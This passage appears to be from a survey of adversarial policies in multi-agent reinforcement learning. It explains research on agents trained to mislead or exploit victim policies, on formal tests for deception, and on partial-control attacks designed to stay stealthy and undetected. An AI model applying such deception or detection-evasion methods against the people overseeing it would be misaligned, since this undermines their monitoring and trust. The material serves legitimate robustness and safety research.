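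Updating the agent after each journey was not enough, because it was always responding to an outdated version of the observer. Cao and colleagues therefore also adjusted the agent's starting weights after every two journeys, so that its next updates would work better against an observer that was still learning. This agent kept changing its routes and stayed the hardest to read throughout, although its routes were slightly longer. It was also the hardest for pirates to catch, but they still caught it more often as the observer gained experience.

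The police officer in Mareddy and Maity's game also had to infer a goal, but the officer was a learning agent that acted on its own guesses, and the robber received no bonus for fooling it.

### Being hard to predict

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, penalize an agent for being predictable. After each episode, their method fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to some of the agent's observations and actions. It then measures how accurately the surrogate predicts the agent's other actions in that episode. The agent's final reward is

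$$R = \left[(1-\lambda)R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(1-2A)\right](H-T),$$

where R_task is 1 for success and −1 for failure, A is the surrogate's accuracy, H is the maximum length of an episode and T is the actual length. The weight λ sets how much unpredictability matters. With λ = 0.5, an agent that succeeds after 40 of 100 steps earns 45 if the surrogate predicts a quarter of its actions, but only 15 if it predicts three quarters.

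The method changes only the reward, so it works with both DQN and PPO. Shymanski and colleagues used DQN for an agent that crosses a grid while an opponent places obstacles, and PPO for a "minnow" that must swim past a "shark". The best balance between success and unpredictability came at λ = 0.8 in the grid and 0.5 in the shark game. At higher values, agents became erratic and failed more often.

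Acting at random is the simplest way to be unpredictable, so the researchers tested whether randomness explained the result. They added noise to an ordinary minnow until its actions were as random as those of the minnow trained with λ = 0.5, but the noisy minnow was still easier to predict. At any given λ, the randomness of an agent's actions was also almost unrelated to how hard it was to predict. The trained minnow therefore seems to follow a pattern that the surrogate cannot capture. In one game, it moved briefly toward the shark and then curved away, which the researchers compare to baiting a predator.

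Calling this deception is a stretch. The shark always steers toward the minnow's current position, so it does not predict where the minnow is going and cannot have a false belief about it. The surrogate does try to predict the minnow's actions, but it is not a player in the game, and failing to predict an action is different from believing something false. A minnow that always feinted left before swimming right would be easy for the surrogate to predict, yet it could fool an opponent that had never seen the trick.

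The surrogates were also deliberately simple. In the grid, the surrogate was a decision tree that used at most three yes-or-no tests to predict an action. A better model might predict the same agents easily, and Shymanski and colleagues did not test those agents against opponents that learn.

### Can a trained policy intend to deceive?

Intent seems hard to attribute to a neural network, but some researchers define it purely by behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used such definitions in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* to check automatically whether a trained agent was deceptive.

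In their first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and a target that cannot see its strength decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

The target follows a fixed policy of attacking only signallers that retreat. An honest signaller earns 3 points when strong and 1 when weak, for an average of 2.8. One that always defends loses a point when it is weak but avoids the attack, so it averages 2.9. The signaller, trained by trial and error with no safeguards, learned to defend every time.

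Whether this counts as deception depends on three conditions:

- The target has a false belief. It acts as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak.
- The signaller does not share that belief.
- The signaller intends to influence the target's decision. If the target were certain not to attack, the signaller would switch to the honest policy, so preventing the attack must be its reason for bluffing.

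A weak signaller that defends meets all three, so this small experiment supports using "mislead" even in its narrowest sense. Sahbane and colleagues also used the check during training to reject deceptive policies, and the signaller then learned the best honest one. But the game lasts a single step and has an obvious solution. The check also runs through every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large game.

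Judged by the same conditions, the evidence about adversarial policies is incomplete. The adversary in You Shall Not Pass may meet the condition for intent, since it would have no reason to hold contorted positions if the runner were certain to fall anyway. But nobody has identified a false statement that the runner acts on as if it were true. In Rescue the General, an obvious candidate is the statement that the red player is on another team. To test whether blue players act on that belief, researchers would have to reveal red's role to them and see whether they behave differently.

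## What limits the behaviour an adversary can choose?

An attacker can never choose from all possible policies, so the best of them, called the best response, may be unavailable. The environment's rules and physics exclude some policies, the attacker may lack the means to carry out others, and some would reveal the attack. The training algorithm may also fail to find a policy that meets these conditions.

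On a motorway, an adversary cannot drive through another car or block three lanes with one van, and it will soon attract the police if it reverses into traffic. Even if a subtler manoeuvre would avoid all these problems, the adversary might never discover it during training.

Limiting the adversary reduces the damage it can do but doesn't make the victim play better. If the rules of the two-step blocking game banned lying down, the adversary's best win rate would drop from 64% to 19%, but the victim would still take too many long strides, so it would become exploitable again if the ban were lifted.

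### When falling over loses the game

In You Shall Not Pass, the result depends only on whether the runner crosses the finish line, so the adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained in 2019 could win while lying on the ground. In Kick and Defend, the goalkeeper must also stay within three units of the goal, which a robot on the ground can easily do. In Sumo Humans, however, a player wins by remaining standing after its opponent falls, so an adversary that drops to the ground loses immediately.

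The rule against falling removed the kind of attack that worked in the other two games, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring instead. This worked much better than ordinary play against the first of three victims, which fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the second and third victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents from self-play.

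Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules in the adversary's favour. In the original game, a match ended in a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. They counted such a fall as a loss, which let an adversary win without contact. Their reward treated draws like losses, so under the original rules an adversary would have had to learn to touch the victim first.

### Bystanders that take no part in the task

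An attacker's role can limit its behaviour as much as the rules do. Peng and colleagues studied adversaries that are neither opponents nor teammates of the victim. They argue that deliberately damaging other people's devices is generally against the rules and could be expensive for the attacker. Taking over somebody else's car would require thousands of hours of work by professional hackers and might still fail. In an open environment such as a road, however, anyone can add their own car.

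In 2025 experiments with StarCraft II, the victims commanded one army and the game's built-in AI commanded the other. Neutral units shared the map but could not directly harm the victims' army. These units moved at random while the victims trained. The researchers then froze the victims' policies and trained some of the neutral units to make the victims lose.

The network that estimated the adversaries' reward at each step learned only from final results. Its estimates for a whole game had to add up to a value based on the outcome. In the driving experiments, the adversaries were additional cars.

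| Victim's task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one marine | 100% | 4% |
| One large walking machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines on each side | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed armies of ten on each side | 96% | 0% |
| Three victim cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One victim car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These are large effects for agents that take no part in the task, but the experiments do not show how the adversaries achieved them. They may have simply obstructed the victims, since a neutral unit can stand in a narrow passage and a neutral car can slow down in front of the victim. The victims may also have reacted badly to seeing units that no longer moved at random. A masking test could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Peng and colleagues did not run one.

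The attack generally became stronger with more adversaries, although the researchers note that a large group of bystanders is easier to detect. Victims were also easier to attack when their task was difficult. The adversaries needed much longer training in the match between two groups of eight marines, which was easy for the victims, than on the harder maps.

Peng and colleagues then retrained a team of victims against three adversaries with fixed policies. The victims' win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without an attack. Adapting to the adversaries had apparently made them worse at the original task. Their training had not settled by the end, so a longer run might have produced a better balance.

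An existing defence called PATROL, which trains victims against adversaries, did better in the match between single marines. The protected victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. When the researchers changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38%. This result does not separate the effect of retraining from that of changing the number. PATROL also assumes a two-player game, so it was not designed for a varying number of bystanders.

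### Controlling an agent only some of the time

Peng and colleagues' attacker fully controls its own agents. Somebody who hijacks an agent may have to share control with its original program or operator. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model this by mixing the attacker's policy with the default policy, which is how the agent would behave if there were no attack:

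$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{default}}(a \mid s) + \epsilon\,\pi_\alpha(a \mid s)$$

At each step, the attacker's policy π_α chooses the action with probability ε, and the default policy chooses it otherwise. Liu and colleagues call ε the attack budget. It is unrelated to the ε in PPO's clipping range or in DQN's exploration rule. A budget of 1 gives the attacker full control, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, and a budget of 0 means no attack.

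In the two-step game, suppose the default policy always blocks upright, which makes the victim fall with probability 0.1 per step. The attacker prefers to lie down, which makes the victim fall with probability 0.4. With a budget of 0.25, the probability of a fall at each step is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.175. The adversary wins 1 − 0.825², or about 32%, of games.

| Attack budget | Chance of a fall per step | Adversary's win rate | Chance of lying down at least once in two steps |
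|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 19% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 32% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 44% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 64% | 100% |

With a quarter of the control, the attacker gets a little over a quarter of the possible gain. The attack is also less obvious, because in more than half of games the adversary never lies down. When it does lie down, anyone who knows that the default policy always blocks upright will notice. The budget limits how often the adversary behaves strangely, but not how strange each action is.

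The attacker still faces an MDP, because the default policy is as fixed as the victim's. If T_α again stands for the transition probabilities against the frozen victim, the probability of reaching state s′ after the attacker's policy selects action a is

$$T_\epsilon(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\epsilon)\sum_{b}\pi_{\text{default}}(b \mid s)\,T_\alpha(s' \mid s,b) + \epsilon\,T_\alpha(s' \mid s,a).$$

The first term covers the steps on which the default policy takes over and chooses an action b. The rewards mix in the same way. PPO can train the adversary on this MDP without changes. The attacker does not need to know the default policy, because that policy's interventions already affect the outcomes PPO learns from.

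The best policy under partial control may differ from the best one under full control. An attack that needs a long unbroken sequence of actions becomes almost useless. In the fighting game that McDonald and colleagues studied, one special move requires an attack action on 15 steps in a row. If the default policy never chose those actions, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 would complete an attempt with probability 0.2¹⁵, or about one in 30 billion. Partial control favours attacks that do some damage immediately and still work when the default policy takes over.

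### What the attack budget guarantees

Liu and colleagues proved limits on how much an attacker can achieve with a given budget. They assume that the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If V is the victim's value without the attack and V_ε its value under attack, then

$$|V - V_\epsilon| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

A second bound concerns how different the game looks. Let d(s) be the share of time the game spends in state s, with later steps counting for less because of the discount factor γ, and let d_ε(s) be the same share under attack. Then

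$$\sum_s |d(s) - d_\epsilon(s)| \le \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof starts with the total variation between the mixed policy and the default policy, which is at most ε at any step. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions. The absolute changes in the next-state probabilities therefore add up to at most 2ε per step. These changes accumulate over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which gives the bound on the states. The victim's value changes because the game reaches different states and because the adversary's actions affect rewards within each state. Adding these two effects gives the first bound.

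Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a large enough budget to do serious damage. However, their formulas provide very little information at the discount factors that researchers usually choose. With γ = 0.99, the victim's value always lies between 0 and 100, so no attack can change it by more than 100. The first bound is 20,000ε, which is below 100 only if ε is less than 0.005, meaning that the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200. The second bound is 198ε, but the sum it limits can never exceed 2, so it is informative only for ε below about 0.01.

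Liu and colleagues used budgets from 0.2 to 1 in their experiments. At 0.2, the first bound would allow a change of 4,000 in a quantity that cannot change by more than 100. At that budget, the bound would be informative only if γ were below 0.6, and the victim would then give almost no weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead. The researchers acknowledge that the bound covers the worst case and may be loose, especially when γ is close to 1.

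A better proof could not make the guarantee useful at these budgets, because in some games even rare attacks can greatly reduce the victim's value. For example, a game could give the victim 1 at every step until the attacker's policy gets its first turn, and nothing from then on. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker gets a turn within the first 20 steps in 99% of games. At γ = 0.99, the victim's value drops from 100 to about 4. Even a budget of 0.005 would reduce it by a third. The budget limits the rate of harmful actions, but a long game gives the attacker many chances to act, and one harmful action may be enough to end the victim's rewards.

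A third result remains informative at larger budgets. The adversary's policy affects the probabilities of the states that can follow each of the victim's actions, and Liu and colleagues show that these probabilities also change by at most ε in total variation. In the two-step game, for example, a long stride never leads to a fall when the default policy blocks upright. With a budget of 0.25, a long stride leads to a fall with probability 0.2, which is within the limit. An observer could easily miss such a change on a single step but could detect it statistically by recording hundreds of steps.

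### Are limited attacks harder to notice?

Liu and colleagues also let the attacker choose the budget. They point out that an unrestricted attack like Gleave and colleagues' is obvious even in a still image, because the blocker is lying in a contorted position. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can accept less control in return for behaviour closer to the default.

The researchers tested this in RoboSumo, a simulated sumo contest between multi-legged robots, using PPO to train the adversaries for 20 million steps. The main comparison was between an adversary with a budget of 0.2 and one with full control, using policies chosen to have equal win rates. The adversary with the limited budget changed the distributions of the most variable features in the victim's observations much less than the one with full control did.

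The researchers also measured the shift at budgets of 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for three types of robot, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution would have to move to match another. The limited attacks again caused much smaller shifts than full control, both by this measure and by two other measures of distance. In videos, agents with smaller budgets looked more like agents not under attack.

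The theoretical bounds are uninformative at these budgets, so all the evidence for stealth comes from these experiments. The method is probably well suited to robots that can recover from a few bad movements. If the attacker's policy controls one step in five, the default policy has time to correct the robot's posture before it becomes too unusual. The method might work less well in a game with irreversible moves.

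Stealth also had a price. Liu and colleagues scored adversaries by counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, so an even match would give 0.5. Against victims without a defence, the scores were:

| Attack budget | Adversary's score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

Among policies that won equally often, the one with the smaller budget disturbed the victim's observations less. This does not mean that an attacker can give up 80% of its control without becoming weaker. With a budget of 0.3, the adversary was only slightly better than an evenly matched opponent. Full control produces a much stronger adversary when training succeeds, so the unrestricted policy in the comparison was probably well short of its best.

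Another measurement by Liu and colleagues suggests that the benefit varies between robots. They listed ten of the most variable features in the victim's observations during normal play and under each kind of attack. For the Bug robots, eight of the features listed for normal play were also listed under the limited attack, and five under the unrestricted one. The two attacks did not differ for the other robots, with six features remaining under each for Spider and nine for Ant. The measure is coarse because it shows which features vary but not by how much.

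Nobody tried to detect the attack in any of these tests. A monitoring program might detect a small shift that is invisible in a video, or a guard might ignore a large one. Comparing an agent's actions with its usual behaviour would be a more direct check, but Liu and colleagues note that many multi-agent systems keep each agent's actions and rewards private.

Random mixing is also a better model of a hijacking than of deliberate restraint, because a hijacker may not be able to choose when the original program regains control. An attacker with full control who wants to look normal could follow the default policy most of the time and deviate when it matters most.

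### Crashes that are the tested car's fault

In 2018, Behzadan and Munir trained an attacking car in the TORCS racing simulator that suddenly drove into another car, which is hard to overlook. Nothing in its reward required it to drive like a person. One of the subtler rewards they wrote but did not test included a penalty if the adversary itself crashed.

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden criticised the TORCS test because the attacking car approached its victim from behind at high speed and would have been to blame for the crash. They wanted collisions that exposed a fault in the tested car, so they put the adversary in front.

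Kuutti and colleagues had two cars drive in the same direction along a straight highway, with the adversary in front. The adversary could only accelerate or brake, and the researchers limited its acceleration to between −6 and 2 metres per second squared and kept its speed within a fixed range. The victim was a neural network that had learned to follow two seconds behind the car ahead. If it ran into the adversary, the researchers considered the victim at fault.

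The adversary learned with A2C, an algorithm that, like PPO, makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but without PPO's clipping. Its reward at each step was

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\, 100\right),$$

where t_h is the distance between the cars divided by the victim's speed. At the intended gap of two seconds, the adversary earned 0.5 per step, and at half a second it earned 2, so the reward was dense.

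Kuutti and colleagues tested two victims, one trained to imitate examples of driving and the other trained by reinforcement learning. For each victim and speed range, they trained five adversaries for 2,500 episodes each. An episode lasted five minutes unless a collision ended it sooner. Road grip varied between episodes, and neither car could observe it.

| Adversary's speed range (m/s) | Collisions per run, imitation victim | Episodes before first collision, imitation victim | Collisions per run, reinforcement learning victim |
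|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 563 | 0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 245 | 0 |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1,031 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 579 | 2.0 |

In total, the adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation victim and 16 with the victim trained by reinforcement learning. Both victims had learned to drive at 17 to 30 metres per second (about 60 to 110 kilometres per hour). The reinforcement learning victim never crashed when the adversary stayed in that range. Its 16 collisions occurred only when the adversary could drive faster than anything in the victim's training.

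Neither victim had collided in ten hours of conventional simulated driving tests, which used manoeuvres designed by people, including emergency manoeuvres. The imitation victim had looked safer, because its gap to the car ahead never fell below 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the other. The car in front had the same acceleration limits as in the adversarial tests and could drive faster, so the different results came from choosing manoeuvres in response to the victim.

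The adversaries exposed a specific flaw in the imitation victim, which kept accelerating to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking and the victim was approaching much too fast. A careful human driver would slow down in that situation, so these crashes are better evidence of a weakness than those in TORCS.

Limits on speed and acceleration make each moment of driving plausible, but a whole journey may still look odd. One adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the victim approached with high acceleration, then braked as hard as it could. Other drivers would probably notice a car that did this for minutes at a time. To pass as normal traffic, the adversary would also need limits on its behaviour over longer periods.

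### Policies that training fails to find

Kuutti and colleagues' results show that the training algorithm also limits the adversary's behaviour. Raising the adversary's top speed from 30 to 35 metres per second cannot make the best available policy worse, because the adversary can still drive exactly as before. Yet with a minimum speed of 17, the average number of collisions with the imitation victim fell from 487 to 315 per run, and the first collision came almost twice as late. With a minimum speed of 12, collisions fell from 800 to 644.

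The likely reason is that a wider range gives the adversary more behaviour to explore before it finds something that works. The collision counts cover the whole of training, so they partly measure how long the search took, and with five runs per setting, some of the difference could be due to chance. A tighter limit can therefore help an attacker with little training time if the behaviour it excludes is mostly useless.

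The adversary usually settled on one way of causing crashes within a run, but the method varied between runs. In one run, the adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down. In another, it first slowed both cars down, then accelerated to its top speed, waited for the victim to catch up quickly, and braked. Both methods exploited the same flaw. Kuutti and colleagues recommend combining several runs, because a tester who used only one would have found only one of these dangerous situations.

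The reward also influences which policy the adversary finds, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) used PPO to train two adversarial cars at a T-junction in the CARLA driving simulator. Both earned rewards for progress toward their destination, for speed and for steering off the road. One also earned a much larger reward for collisions. The researchers trained each adversary against one victim car and then tested it with two.

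The adversary without a collision reward caused more crashes than the one with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two victims' rates of collision with other cars were 0.55 and 0.40, compared with 0.19 and 0.10 for the adversary that sought collisions and 0 for both victims without an adversary. The victims also had their first collisions sooner, after about 14 seconds instead of 60 and 28. The adversary without the reward drove off the road, which disturbed the victims so much that they ran into each other.

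This does not prove that rewarding collisions is a mistake, because the collision-seeking adversary may have needed more training. Sharif and Marijan trained each adversary for only 101 episodes, about 58,000 steps, whereas Gleave and colleagues used 20 million steps. The collision-seeking adversary's reward was still fluctuating at the end, while the other adversary's had levelled off about halfway through. The collision-seeking adversary's test episodes also tended to end early because of collisions, which left less time for other accidents.

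Neither adversary was subtle, since a car that keeps leaving the road is easy to spot. In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues' exploration bonus led to more natural-looking blocking, although this was not explicitly rewarded. The rules, the victim and the adversary's body were the same as in ordinary PPO training, so the more natural policy was possible there too.

More training of the same kind may not uncover such alternatives, because an adversary that already succeeds with one behaviour has little incentive to try another. Gleave and colleagues stopped at 20 million steps because further training brought diminishing returns, and they had already tried 100 random combinations of training settings on two of their games. A new starting point, a different reward or an exploration bonus is more likely to produce a different behaviour.

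## How much must the adversary know about its victim?

In their 2019 experiments, Gleave and colleagues let the adversary see the positions of both robots and rewarded it at the end of each game according to the result. Later researchers have trained adversaries that see less. Others have given the adversary access to the victim's rewards, observations, action probabilities or internal activations.

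Extra information can help an adversary in two ways. It may reveal something the adversary could not otherwise know, such as a hidden card or the contents of an LSTM's memory, and so make a better best response possible. It may also save the adversary from having to learn something. If a frozen victim has no memory and sees the same state as the adversary, its action probabilities and activations depend only on that state, so an adversary with unlimited training could do just as well without seeing them. Because real training is limited, seeing them may still make a large difference.

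### Seeing only part of the environment

*SUB-PLAY* (2024) trains adversaries in games between two teams. The attacker controls one team and knows how many agents the other has, but may see only some of them at any moment, just as a drone cannot see through buildings or beyond the range of its sensors.

The method trains a separate policy for each possible number of visible victims. With three victims, each adversary has four policies, for seeing none, one, two or all three. At every step, the adversary counts the victims it can see and uses the matching policy.

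Each policy has its own replay memory, and some memories fill slowly. In one test, an adversary saw all three victims 65% of the time and none of them 4% of the time. The method therefore copies steps from one memory to another. For a situation that makes up no more than half of all steps, the probability of copying a step into its memory is

$$p = (0.5 - f + \sigma)^{d/\sqrt{n}},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Here f is the situation's share of all steps, σ is the standard deviation of these shares, d is the difference in the number of visible victims, and n is the number of policies. In the example, σ is about 0.24. A step with one victim in view enters the memory for seeing none with probability 0.84, and a step with all three in view enters it with probability 0.59. Rare situations thus borrow experience, mostly from similar ones.

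Copying works because the training algorithms, DDPG and its multi-agent version MADDPG, are off-policy. Like DQN, they learn action values from stored steps, but they can also handle continuous actions.

The researchers tested the method in two simple pursuit games. In Predator-prey, the victims were slow predators with frozen policies, and the adversaries were faster prey. World Communication adds food for the prey, a forest that hides agents, and a lead predator that can see everyone. The predators' performance score combined how often they caught the prey and how often they collided with it. The baseline was their score against simple prey that moved at a fixed speed and changed direction only after collisions.

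| Limit on the adversary's view | Victims' performance, ordinary adversarial training | Victims' performance, separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Victims hidden at random | about 64% of baseline | 52% |
| Limited range | about 65% | 56% |
| Forest | about 73% | 59% |

The figures for ordinary training are calculated from the relative improvements that *SUB-PLAY* reports. Both attacks benefit from the weak baseline, since prey that flees is harder to catch than prey that doesn't. The new method also kept the best version of each policy found during training, so its lead may not come only from using separate policies.

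Hiding information from the adversary hurt its performance surprisingly little. In one set of Predator-prey tests, where the adversary was the prey, the predators caught it in 49% of games when it could see everything, 40% when each predator was hidden a quarter of the time, and 54% when it never saw a predator. The prey usually fled to the edge of the map at top speed, which doesn't require much knowledge of where the predators are. The researchers suggest that hiding a little information helped because it simplified the adversary's input.

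### Knowing the victim's rewards

An adversary trained with plain PPO maximizes its own reward. In a zero-sum game, this also minimizes the victim's reward, but many games are not quite zero-sum. They may penalize both players for a draw or reward them for progress during the game. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximize the difference between its return and the victim's. This method requires the attacker to know the victim's reward at each step, which the researchers argue players can usually work out from the result and public statistics, such as the number of units destroyed.

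Their algorithm adds a second value network, which predicts the victim's return from what the adversary sees. Each of the adversary's actions then has two estimated advantages, one for the adversary (A_α) and one for the victim (A_ν). The algorithm maximizes the difference between two clipped objectives:

$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min(\rho A_\alpha,\ \text{clip}(\rho)A_\alpha) - \min(\rho A_\nu,\ \text{clip}(\rho)A_\nu)\right]$$

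An action that does nothing for the adversary but leaves the victim worse off than expected becomes more likely.

Guo and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this update never reduces the difference in returns. The formula they use is a weaker safeguard, because the minus sign reverses the effect of clipping in the second term. Suppose A_ν is −2 and the new policy makes the action 1.5 times as likely. Ordinary clipping at ε = 0.2 would limit the benefit to 2.4, but the second term contributes 3.0 and continues to grow as the action becomes more likely.

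In sumo, the new objective gives the adversary a reason to prefer a draw to a loss. The winner receives 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, but both receive −1,000 for a draw. An adversary that maximizes only its own reward therefore gains nothing by turning a loss into a draw. When the victim's reward is subtracted from the adversary's, a win is worth 2,000, a draw 0 and a loss −2,000.

In Sumo Ants, the adversary learned to jump to the ground before touching its opponent, which counted as a draw under the original rules. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games but rarely won.

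The researchers tested the method in four robot games and StarCraft II. They also masked the victims by replacing all of the victims' observations of the adversary with zeros.

| Game | Plain PPO adversary's wins | New adversary's wins | New adversary's wins, victim masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 74% | 2% |
| Sumo Humans | 35% | 47% | 33% |
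| Sumo Ants | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| StarCraft II | 36% | 98% | 76% |

In the first two games, the adversary won almost entirely by influencing what the victim saw. In StarCraft II, it won 76% of games even against a masked victim, while the plain PPO adversary won 2%. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of a stronger attack. The result also suggests that much of the improvement came from playing StarCraft better, since most of the wins did not depend on misleading the victim.

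For each robot game, the researchers picked the victim that did best against a plain PPO adversary, which puts plain PPO at a disadvantage. But they used the training settings that Gleave and colleagues had chosen for plain PPO, which favors it. The new method took about 1.4 times as long to run.

The large gap in StarCraft II may partly reflect the choice of reward. Players earn rewards during the game as well as at the end, and an adversary can collect many of them without hurting its opponent. The final result is worth 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so an attacker who rewarded only the result would have a zero-sum game without knowing the victim's rewards, though the sparse reward would make training harder. The researchers acknowledge that their objective is equivalent to plain PPO's in a strictly zero-sum game.

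Some methods also assume a particular kind of victim. Peng and colleagues note that their attack through bystanders relies on estimating part of the victim's action values, so it might need a new objective against a rule-based program that has no such values.

### Choosing the right moment

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker can see the victim's observations and actions but not its weights. This assumption is plausible when both players see the same scene, but not in a game such as poker.

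The attacker trains two additional networks on the games it plays. One predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The other imitates the victim's policy. Together they estimate how the victim would have reacted if the adversary had acted differently. The training objective then becomes

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + w\left(\lVert \hat{a}_\nu - a_\nu \rVert - \lVert \hat{o}_\nu - o_\nu \rVert\right),$$

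where a_ν and o_ν are the victim's recorded next action and observation, and the versions with hats are the predictions for the adversary's new action. The extra term rewards the adversary for changing the victim's action a lot while changing its observation only a little.

The weight w varies from step to step, depending on how much the adversary matters to the victim's decision at that moment. To estimate this, Wu and colleagues use saliency, an explanation method that measures how strongly each input affects a network's output. They apply it to the imitation of the victim. They keep only the inputs that describe the adversary, scale them by their saliency, and measure how far the predicted action moves from the original prediction. If this distance is I, then

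$$w = \frac{1}{1+I}.$$

If the inputs about the adversary are enough to reproduce the victim's action, I is 0 and w is 1. If I is 3, w is 0.25.

In You Shall Not Pass, the new adversaries won about 60% of games on average, compared with about 50% for plain PPO. They reached 50% after 11 million steps, while plain PPO took 20 million. In a simulated version of Pong, the new adversaries' final win rate was 100%, compared with 90% for plain PPO. The extra information improved learning speed and win rates, but by much less than the return difference did in StarCraft II.

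Most of the benefit seems to come from timing. When the researchers kept w constant, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass was about 50%, no better than with plain PPO. When they based w on random saliency values, it fell to about 40%. Three saliency methods all produced win rates of about 60%. Replacing the imitation with the victim's real network made almost no difference, so access to the weights added little once the attacker had a good imitation.

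ARCS, the 2025 method in which a language model writes the adversary's reward, also trains a separate policy to identify critical states, in which a random action would hurt the victim most. Jiang and colleagues then train the adversary further, with an additional reward much like the extra term above but concentrated on these states.

To test the selection of critical states, the researchers forced victims to act at random in some states. In Sumo Humans, the victim's failure rate rose from 65% to 68% when the researchers chose those states at random, and to 88% when they chose the same number of critical states. In a task where a car had to merge onto a highway, the failure rate rose from 43% to 47% with random states and to 72% with critical states.

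Jiang and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights. But the attacker must see the victim's observations and, during training, be able to replace its actions. In practice, this requires a copy of the victim that the attacker can control.

The improvements in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend also appeared in four other tasks, including three in a driving simulator:

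| Task | Plain PPO | Return difference | Reward from language model | Language model and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Reacting to a car cutting in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

In the driving tasks, the language model's reward had the largest effect, raising success rates by 10 to 18 percentage points compared with using the return difference. Training on critical states added a further 3 to 7 points in the six tasks and raised the success rates of the other two attacks by 4 to 8 points.

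Some of the later gain may come from longer training. The search for a reward also involved 16 short training runs, which added interaction with the victim.

### Predicting the victim's next action

An attacker can also use an imitation of the victim during the game. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) uses one to forecast the victim's next action and gives the adversary that forecast as an additional input. It trains the adversary on the same objective as Guo and colleagues, the difference in returns.

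The forecast comes from an imitator network, which trains against a second network. The second network learns to distinguish the victim's recorded behaviour from the imitator's, while the imitator learns to make the two indistinguishable. The imitator and the adversary train at the same time. Because there are few recordings to imitate early on, the researchers also tested an enhanced imitator that earns a reward for lowering the adversary's return, which makes it a somewhat stronger opponent than the real victim.

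The researchers tested each adversary in 1,000 games against the same victims:

| Game | Self-play | Plain PPO | Return difference | With forecasts | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The effect of the forecasts is clearest in comparison with the adversary that used only the return difference, since both had the same objective. Forecasts doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans, where the adversary learned to kneel on both knees and dodge its opponent's attacks. They helped a little in Kick and Defend but not in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, all three adversaries that used the return difference mostly played for draws and avoided defeat in about 80% of games.

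Bui and colleagues then reversed the masking test by hiding the victim from the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, the self-play blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, because an ordinary blocker has to see where the runner is going. The plain PPO adversary's win rate fell only from 56% to 48%, and that of the adversary trained on the return difference fell from 68% to 65%. These adversaries barely needed to see the runner, which may also explain why a forecast of the runner's next action helped so little.

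In Sumo Humans, hiding the victim from the adversaries reduced the win rates of the two without forecasts to 0% and 1%, but those with forecasts still won 66% to 69% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to the imitator's forecasts. However, the imitator could still see the whole game, so its forecasts also gave the adversary information about the current situation.

In Kick and Defend, all five win rates stayed exactly the same when the adversary could not see the victim. The goalkeeper might ignore the kicker and watch the ball, but a reporting error is a more likely explanation for identical results across five different policies.

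### How do the informed attacks compare with plain PPO?

Most of these studies tested You Shall Not Pass, and in each of those the best informed attack beat plain PPO by 10 to 34 percentage points. But none of these attacks did better than Gleave and colleagues' best plain PPO adversary, which won 86% of games.

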